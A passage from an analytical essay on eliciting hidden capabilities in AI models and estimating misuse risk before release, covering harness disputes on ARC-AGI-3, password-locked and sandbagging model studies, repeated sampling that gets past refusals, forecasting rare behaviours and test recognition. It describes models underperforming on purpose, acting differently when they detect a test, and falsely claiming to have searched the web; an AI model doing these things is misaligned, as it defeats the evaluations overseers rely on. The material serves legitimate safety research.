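In one recent example, the testers changed the software around the model rather than the wording of the prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports the new model's scores with two harnesses. A harness is the software that a tester uses to run a model through a benchmark. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

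The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. The Standard harness lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning state, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. The comparison is imperfect because the 62.7% run used maximum reasoning effort and the other run apparently did not, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*. If anything, that makes the higher score more surprising.

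A similar dispute took place in July over an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 7.8% in the official test, where the software discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI then ran the model with two settings of its programming interface, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself, so it is weaker evidence than the two Astra scores, which came from ARC Prize.

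François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded by ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer of the interface could use, provided that testers reported the settings and the cost. This is close to the distinction between eliciting an ability and supplying it, since building in knowledge of how the puzzles work does some of the solving for the model, unlike preserving the model's own reasoning.

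Astra's 99.9% score came from the combination of model and software, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. Astra needed the right software to reach that score, but if the software were mainly responsible, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol should have scored far higher than 38.3% with similar software.

The 37-point difference is also not Astra's elicitation gap, because neither score measures ordinary use. If most customers' software keeps the model's reasoning by default, 99.9% may be closer to what they get, and the standard test suffers from *under-elicitation*, meaning that the tester made too little effort to match what realistic users could obtain. The Standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models under common conditions, but a developer judging a dangerous ability needs the strongest set-up that its users could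 assemble. OpenAI had a strong incentive to look for that set-up on ARC-AGI-3, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with the 99.9%. A high score on a test of weapons knowledge would bring the company no such benefit.

### Elicitation measured in training compute

AISI cites only unnamed research for its claim that elicitation can match a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The source is probably *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which gives the same numbers. But Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase and some more than a twentyfold one, so five and twenty were not the ends of a range.

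Their unit is the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ reaches a certain score when someone adds a technique such as a better prompt. Without the technique, a model of the same kind would need more training, $C'$, to reach that score. The gain is

$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues searched published results for small models that beat larger ones with the help of a technique; they ran no experiments of their own. One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The fine-tuning therefore helped more on those tests than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. On question answering, the larger model it beat had taken only about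 7 times as much computation.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
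| An agent scaffold called LATS | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

The figures suggest that in 2023, additions to a finished model that took little compute could improve particular scores as much as a much larger training run would have. They don't show how much more a current model could do with better prompts. Several of the techniques involve fine-tuning, and some of that training may have taught new skills instead of eliciting old ones. The gains also tend to be narrow. Training a model on examples of people following instructions improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but it didn't improve scores on many other language benchmarks.

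The sample probably also favors techniques that work, since researchers seldom write papers about those that don't. Davidson and colleagues say they don't have high confidence in the individual estimates, and that it is unclear how the gains change as models grow. Developers now train many models to reason step by step before answering, so prompting them to do so may add much less than it did in 2023. AISI's claim is best read as a reminder that the gap can be large.

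### Abilities planted behind a password

When a search with prompts finds nothing, the tester usually can't tell whether the prompts were bad or the ability was absent. Researchers avoid this problem by planting the ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to perform like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

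Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters. The tasks included writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less information than a full solution does. Both results fit the idea that eliciting an ability takes less information than teaching it.

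Training on one locked task also helped recover others. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model on both programming and mathematics, training it on demonstrations from one helped recover the other, even when each had its own password. Demonstrations from areas that weren't locked were not very effective.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below what they could do with the password, no matter how many of these answers they trained on. This is a problem for developers who test a new model using demonstrations written by an older one. Greenblatt and colleagues thought it weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which had relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

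When nobody can write a good demonstration but a program can check whether an answer is correct, the tester can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues generated 640 solutions per round, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the ability to write programs and explain mistakes in code, as long as the locked model already succeeded often enough. On mathematics, the locked model rarely found a correct solution when the weak model it imitated was very poor, so the training had few correct solutions to reinforce.

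The study compares fine-tuning methods and contains little about prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues describe their models as poorly suited to judging jailbreaks and similar methods, because they made no special effort to make the models resist them.

### A blinded search for underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also used locked models, but put testers in a more realistic position than Hofstätter and colleagues' comparison of techniques in *The Elicitation Game*, because they didn't know which models were hiding something. The experiment divided researchers from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic into two teams. The first team prepared five models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless they received a password. The other three were harmless, although the first team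 could give them odd habits to confuse the testers. The second team had to work out which models were locked.

The testers had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could try any prompts, read the transcripts and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones.

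In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to sixteen correct demonstrations from a stronger model. A single demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in every underperforming model. The testers still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the training sometimes improved the harmless models too. Demonstrations from tests on which a model wasn't underperforming did not work, and neither did training it not to refuse. This agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' result for areas outside the locked set, and it means the tester needs correct answers to the same kind of task.

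Taylor and colleagues count the improvements in harmless models as false alarms, which is right if the aim is to catch a model that underperforms on purpose. For a release decision, these improvements look more like successful detections. A harmless model that does much better after one demonstration was also capable of more than the earlier prompts brought out, and the developer needs to know that whatever the reason.

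The experiment can't give reliable error rates because it used only ten models, across a trial and the final game, and one team of testers. The testers' task was also harder than finding an ability no one has tried to hide, because their colleagues were trying to fool them. But Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock by training than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

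Newer work has looked for a method between prompting and training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used prefilling to get a signal from password-locked models without the password. In prefilling, the tester writes the opening of the model's answer and lets the model continue. This requires no demonstrations, but it recovered only part of the suppressed ability.

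### Training a small part of the model

The study of limited-parameter fine-tuning by Kane and colleagues is the most recent attempt to find what prompts miss, although it is about behaviours more than abilities. The earlier result with Qwen3.6 came from the following measure. The researchers fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. They then divide the resulting score for the behaviour, $e_p$, by the score after training all of them, $e_1$:

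$$R=\frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

For Qwen3.6, $R$ was 0.64 against 0.00 at $p=5\%$. The method depends on choosing a suitable fraction. If it is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, the model can learn any of the behaviours, so the difference disappears.

Kane and colleagues first trained five pairs of small models, planting a hidden bad habit in one model of each pair, such as failing to warn users about obvious dangers. The habit appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten types of prompt attack, with 100 responses from each model to each attack, failed to distinguish the two models in a pair. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters did distinguish them, because the model with the hidden habit picked it up faster and displayed it more strongly.

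The examples didn't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues also tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection other researchers had built for practising audits, using examples that were only related to each model's habit. The method still distinguished the seven models from the original model. However, Kane and colleagues had chosen these seven partly because they displayed their habits clearly.

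The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, a behaviour that nobody planted. Training 15% to 25% of the parameters in a small add-on was enough to bring this out strongly in Gemma, but not in two models of similar size without the tendency. Together with the Qwen result, this suggests that the method also works outside artificial cases.

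But the researchers already knew about both natural behaviours and had examples of them to train on, whereas an auditor would have to guess what to look for. The method also doesn't reveal which prompt triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit, or established how often it misses a hidden behaviour or gives a false alarm. The results also don't show that the method would work for dangerous abilities. The experiments measure how readily a model shows a behaviour it can already produce, while a test for software attacks has to establish whether the model can carry them out at all. Donoway and colleagues' results on small sets of trainable parameters suggest that something similar may hold for abilities, but nobody has yet combined the two lines of work into a tested audit method.

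### What a failed search with prompts is worth

A failed search is evidence of absence only to the extent that the search would have found the ability if it had been there. Let $h$ be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and $s$ the probability that the search would find it in that case. If the search never reports an ability that doesn't exist, the probability that the model has it after a failed search is

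$$P=\frac{h(1-s)}{h(1-s)+(1-h)}$$

Suppose the developer starts with a probability of 30%. If the search would find nine out of ten such abilities, a failed search lowers the probability to about 4%. If it would find half of them, the probability falls only to about 18%. If it would find one in ten, the probability is 28%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. The number of prompts in the report doesn't show how likely the search was to find the ability. Ten thousand rewordings of the same question may have a lower $s$ than twenty prompts from somebody who knows the subject well.

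The evidence from planted models suggests that $s$ can be low for prompting alone, at least when someone has trained the model to hide the ability. It is much higher for fine-tuning on correct demonstrations of the same task. A developer with such demonstrations and access to the weights therefore has little excuse for stopping at prompts, especially before publishing the weights. For a hosted product without fine-tuning, a failed search with prompts is more relevant, since customers are limited to similar methods. But customers far outnumber testers and have much longer to search.

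Fine-tuning can also miss abilities that no available expert has, because nobody can write the demonstrations to train on. Reinforcement learning may help, but it requires a way to check the answers and a model that already succeeds at least occasionally. Negative results are therefore weakest as evidence about the most novel abilities, and a developer can't fix this just by testing for longer.

All of this assumes that results on planted abilities carry over to natural ones. Natural abilities may be harder to elicit, for two reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at the hidden task before locking them, which may have made the ability unusually easy to elicit. They also added the lock to a finished model, and such late changes may be shallow. To test the second possibility, they trained very small models from scratch with the lock already in place, on a toy task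 of applying simple functions in sequence. These models took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, although the total was still small.

In other respects, natural abilities should be easier to bring out. Nobody has trained the model to ignore the obvious prompts, and in many known cases a few examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning was enough to reveal the ability. A natural ability may also appear weakly under many different prompts, giving a patient tester clues to follow, whereas a password-protected ability stays hidden until the prompt includes the password.

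Planted models are therefore more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. If a method can't find an ability that researchers know is present, a developer shouldn't rely on it to show that an unknown one is absent. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a method that works on an easily unlocked model may fail on one that is harder to unlock. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show that planted knowledge can resist both prompting and some kinds of fine-tuning. The best check would be a large collection of natural abilities that testers had missed and users later found, but Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few such cases, so they used planted abilities instead.

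## From rare successes to an estimate of risk

A search for a hidden capability may end with three successes in 3,000 attempts, or with none in 1,000. To draw a conclusion about a released product from either result, a developer needs elementary probability and an assumption about how users will choose their prompts, and most of the serious mistakes come from the assumption.

### How a rare success becomes a likely one

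Suppose a model succeeds with probability $p$ each time someone submits a particular prompt in a new conversation. The software draws every answer afresh, so one attempt doesn't affect the next. The model fails once with probability $1-p$ and fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P=1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1/1,000, a user who tries once will almost certainly fail. But the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000.

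As in the earlier example of the software exploit, rare successes are useful only if the user has an easy way to check answers. On average, 3,000 attempts produce three correct answers and 2,997 wrong ones. Even an imperfect check helps a lot. If it accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, about 33 answers remain, and one in eleven is correct, compared with one in a thousand before.

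Repeated sampling can also get past a model's refusals. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak and sampled 10,000 answers to each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

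An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and with this many draws, even rare mistakes by the judge can affect the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate.

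Drawing 10,000 answers per request is also expensive. Angell and colleagues get similar estimates from 10 to 20 times fewer samples with a technique called *importance sampling*. They steer a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, draw $k$ answers from the copy, and then correct for the steering:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{steered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

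Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the steered copy is 100 times as likely to give as the original model counts as one hundredth of a success. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model.

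Putting a benchmark score into the formula for $P$ can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a model tries each of 1,000 tasks once and solves one. It may have a 1/1,000 chance of solving each task, in which case 3,000 attempts at any one task would probably solve it. Or it may always solve that one task and never the other 999, in which case repeated attempts at the others are useless. The score is the same in both cases, so the tester has to repeat individual tasks to find out which is true.

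### What a test without a success rules out

A model with success rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without a success with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

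This result is weaker than it may seem. A model with a success rate of 1/1,000 has a 37% chance of producing no successes in the test, but a user who makes 3,000 attempts will probably succeed at least once. If users make a million attempts in total, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 successes. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a success.

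The trials also have to be independent. A tester might reach 1,000 trials by making 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks. If the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the repeats add no information and the tester has only 50 independent results. The upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model can do is then about 6%, not 0.3%.

### When the attacker searches

The formula for repeated attempts and the $3/n$ bound both treat $p$ as fixed. That is reasonable for a person who keeps resubmitting one prompt, or for a large group of users whose prompts resemble the test prompts. But an attacker who gets a partial answer will keep the wording that produced it and try a variation. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on attempt $i$ after all the earlier attempts have failed, the chance of at least one success is

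$$P=1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

In an invented example, an attacker starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success on each attempt and learns enough to double that chance after every ten attempts. The chance of at least one success in 150 attempts is about 97%, compared with 0.15% if the attacker learns nothing. A tester who drew 1,000 prompts at random would almost certainly have found no success and reported an upper bound of 0.3%. That bound would be correct for randomly chosen prompts but would not apply to this attacker. Once the attacker publishes a working prompt, the next person may succeed on the first attempt.

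Measured probabilities depend heavily on how the tester chooses prompts, even when nobody is attacking the model. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which studied extreme resource consumption in twelve models, also found that estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that jailbreaks can make a rare failure much more common. A developer who reports a one-in-a-million rate should therefore state which prompts it applies to.

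### Extrapolating from the most successful prompts

Even if a model never misbehaves in a test of 1,000 prompts, some of the prompts will have come closer than others to making it misbehave. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast how effective the best prompt would be in a much larger set.

They begin by measuring each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. They convert this probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and look at how the highest scores grow with the number of prompts. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

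$$\psi_n=\alpha+\beta\ln n$$

This is a straight line in $\ln n$. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts they expect after release.

In an invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ by 0.75, which is equivalent to a straight line in $\psi$.

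| Number of prompts | $-\ln p$ for the best prompt | Chance that one answer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 3.80 | 1 in 45 |

A tester who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably see no successes. From the forecast, the tester would still learn that somebody among a million users may find a prompt that works after a few dozen attempts. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer across all the prompts is harmful, using the product formula above with one $p_i$ for each prompt. They found this chance can be high even when no single prompt is very effective.

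In the main experiment, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues then calculated how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models were to respond with a particular harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

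The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is encouraging, because an overestimate is usually the safer mistake. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

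The method did better in a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse. Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. Their forecasts were right in 75% of the cases where a later prompt worked more than half the time but no test prompt had.

None of these experiments included an attacker who adapts. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and the later set was at most a thousand times larger. Extending the line to billions of prompts would go far beyond what they checked. They also acknowledge that a fit to only ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

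Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Their explanation is that the test may lack a rare *kind* of prompt. Their example is a game in which a model must keep a password secret while users try to extract it. Most of the prompts were moderately difficult, but 0.32% were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the true worst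 case lies far above it. A better way of drawing the line wouldn't help if the ordinary prompts carry little information about the optimised ones.

This may be why the original results looked better. One model wrote all the prompts for a given question from one set of instructions, so they were probably much more alike than the prompts a large public would write. This weakness matters a lot for hidden capabilities, because an unusual kind of prompt is often what reveals them. The forecast is useful for estimating what more prompts of a known kind would achieve, but someone still has to discover the other kinds.

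### Replaying ordinary conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation instead estimates how often a new model will misbehave in everyday use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader checks the reply for misbehaviour. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

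The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violent crime, and false claims about having used a tool. For comparison, they used OpenAI's standard test, which consists of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only the nine categories that concern forbidden content.

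When the real rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the standard test in 7 (54%). The results were much closer when smaller changes were included, with 20 and 16 correct predictions out of 27. Three of the standard test's six misses among the 13 larger changes involved extremist content. In those three cases, the test had found no failures in either the old model or the new one, so it gave no indication that the rate had changed.

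The predicted rates were fairly close too, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. It was, however, closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most.

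The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and they expect better engineering to reduce those differences.

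Outsiders can do something similar without access to private conversations. When 100,000 WildChat conversations replaced recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still good enough for a rough independent check of how a chat model behaves, although nobody has shown that the method works as well for other companies' models.

### When the model recognises the test

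A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so the measured success rate may not apply in real use. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of the model's work as real use or a test. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of those from simulated conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py".

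A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how others were overseeing or grading it. These appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from tests for deception and cheating, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. Explicit statements that the model was in such a test were less common, appearing in 1.2% to 27% of the test samples and 0.018% of real conversations.

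A model might recognise a test of dangerous capabilities and deliberately do badly on it. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats this as a real possibility, and the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, but it also plans to keep evidence that doesn't depend on realism, such as monitoring after release.

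More trials can't correct this kind of error. If a model underperforms whenever it detects a test, a million trials without a success put a tight bound on its success rate in tests but no bound on its success rate elsewhere. Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations is a better check because it doesn't depend on hiding the test from the model. It restored full performance in the blinded search for underperforming models.

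### Why ordinary use is a poor guide to what users can reach

Deployment Simulation makes tests harder to recognise by using ordinary conversations, so it can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that limit could happen nearly 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

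A larger simulation would find rarer failures, but it still wouldn't include a user's search for a better prompt. The replayed messages come from people who were talking to an older model. The new model writes a single reply, so nobody reads a refusal and tries again, and nobody builds a scaffold around the model to take advantage of its new strengths. Williams and colleagues also left out traffic from the programming interface and from OpenAI's coding product Codex, where skilled users are especially likely to do these things. (A separate experiment simulated Codex use by OpenAI's own staff.)

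Most users also never ask for help with the tasks that capability thresholds cover. A model could be excellent at breaking into computer networks without showing it in a million conversations about recipes and homework. The 20 categories describe misbehaviour rather than skill, so the grader wouldn't record the ability unless a reply also broke one of the rules. OpenAI calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing.

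Average behaviour and reachable capability therefore need different tests. To estimate average behaviour, a developer should sample unaltered conversations that represent its users. To estimate what a determined user could obtain, it should have skilled testers search for the best method within the elicitation budget, then measure that method's success rate on new tasks. A larger sample of conversations makes the average more precise, while a longer search can find a better method and so raise the estimate of what the model can do. Replaying a million ordinary conversations with Model M might confirm that customers see a success rate of about 4%, but it wouldn't uncover the prompts and tools that raise it to 38%.

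## The case for testing under varied prompts and settings before release

The developer of Model M could release it on the strength of the 4% success rate that ordinary customers see. Or it could first look for the prompts and tools that raise the rate to 38%. The argument for looking first has four premises:

1. Someone will reach the hidden capability after release.
2. The release will be costly or impossible to undo.
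3. The developer can find the capability beforehand at a bearable cost.
4. Finding it would change what the developer does.

If all four premises hold, the developer should test the model before release with varied prompts, tools, numbers of attempts and training, up to the budget of the people it is worried about. Most of the disagreement is about the premises, and how plausible they are depends on the capability and the form of release.

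### Whether anyone would reach it

After a release, users far outnumber the developer's testers and have much more time, and a prompt that works can spread to all of them. But many would-be attackers know less than the testers about the subject and about how to get good answers from a model. They may also need to do practical work that a model's answers can't do for them, such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

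*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges switched off.

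Only 5.2% of the people with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference is one person (four versus five) and could easily be due to chance. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the language models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. People with language models tended to get further before they failed, and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of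 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, since replaced by several newer generations. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues went back through the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. They looked closely at the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right fragments. Only 12 assembled the DNA correctly, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to have stopped the rest.

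But many of the 56 requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used fragments and a method that could have worked. Counting only those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, not 21%. The models often gave wrong advice and performed badly when prompts were poorly written. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, but a new trial would be needed to show whether more novices would now finish.

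Language models made a much bigger difference to biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to more than 17% with models. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy with models was about three and a half times as high. The study was fairly small, with 57 participants.

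The models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while the models alone scored 49%. So the novices failed to elicit what a plain automated test could, which supports the objection that attackers may lack the necessary skill. But this weakness would be easy to fix, since Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring would have been less useful in the laboratory trial, where the models were often wrong.

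Even a real gain in ability may not increase harm much. Participants in the laboratory trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

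These objections are strongest where a person has to do the physical work. They are much weaker for attacks on computer systems, because a model with tools can carry out most of the attack itself, so the person using it needs far less skill. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

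The first premise can also be true even if the typical attacker would fail. If one success could cause a disaster, the developer has to think about the most capable person likely to try. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. One of the trial's co-authors wrote for METR (2026) that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful, which an eight-week trial can't capture.

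### What a developer can take back

The second premise clearly holds for downloadable weights, because the developer can't recall the copies, but it is debatable for a hosted model. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says biological and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company can withdraw the model, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happens. METR similarly argues that a company can release a closed model and tighten its safeguards if a later trial shows they are too weak. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time.

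Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each month that someone uses a hidden capability to cause a disaster. If the developer hosts the model, discovers the capability and blocks it after six months, the total chance is about 0.6%. If the developer has published the weights and the monthly chance stays the same for ten years, the total is about 11%. In practice, the monthly chance would change, falling as defences improve or rising as people learn to use the model. The advantage of hosting also depends on the developer noticing the problem, and a developer that never looks for the capability may leave a hosted model uncorrected for years.

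METR says its argument fails when the stakes between trials are intolerably high. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Withdrawing a model after such an event could only prevent another one. The second premise can therefore also hold for a hosted model, if a single user could do enormous damage before anyone noticed.

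*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the policy, criticises counting only "instantaneous or irremediable" harms, because a company should track risks long before they become problems. That is a good reason to watch for slower harms, such as mass persuasion. But a slow harm gives the developer of a hosted model more time to respond, so it is a weaker reason to delay release for further tests.

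### Lower bounds and upper bounds

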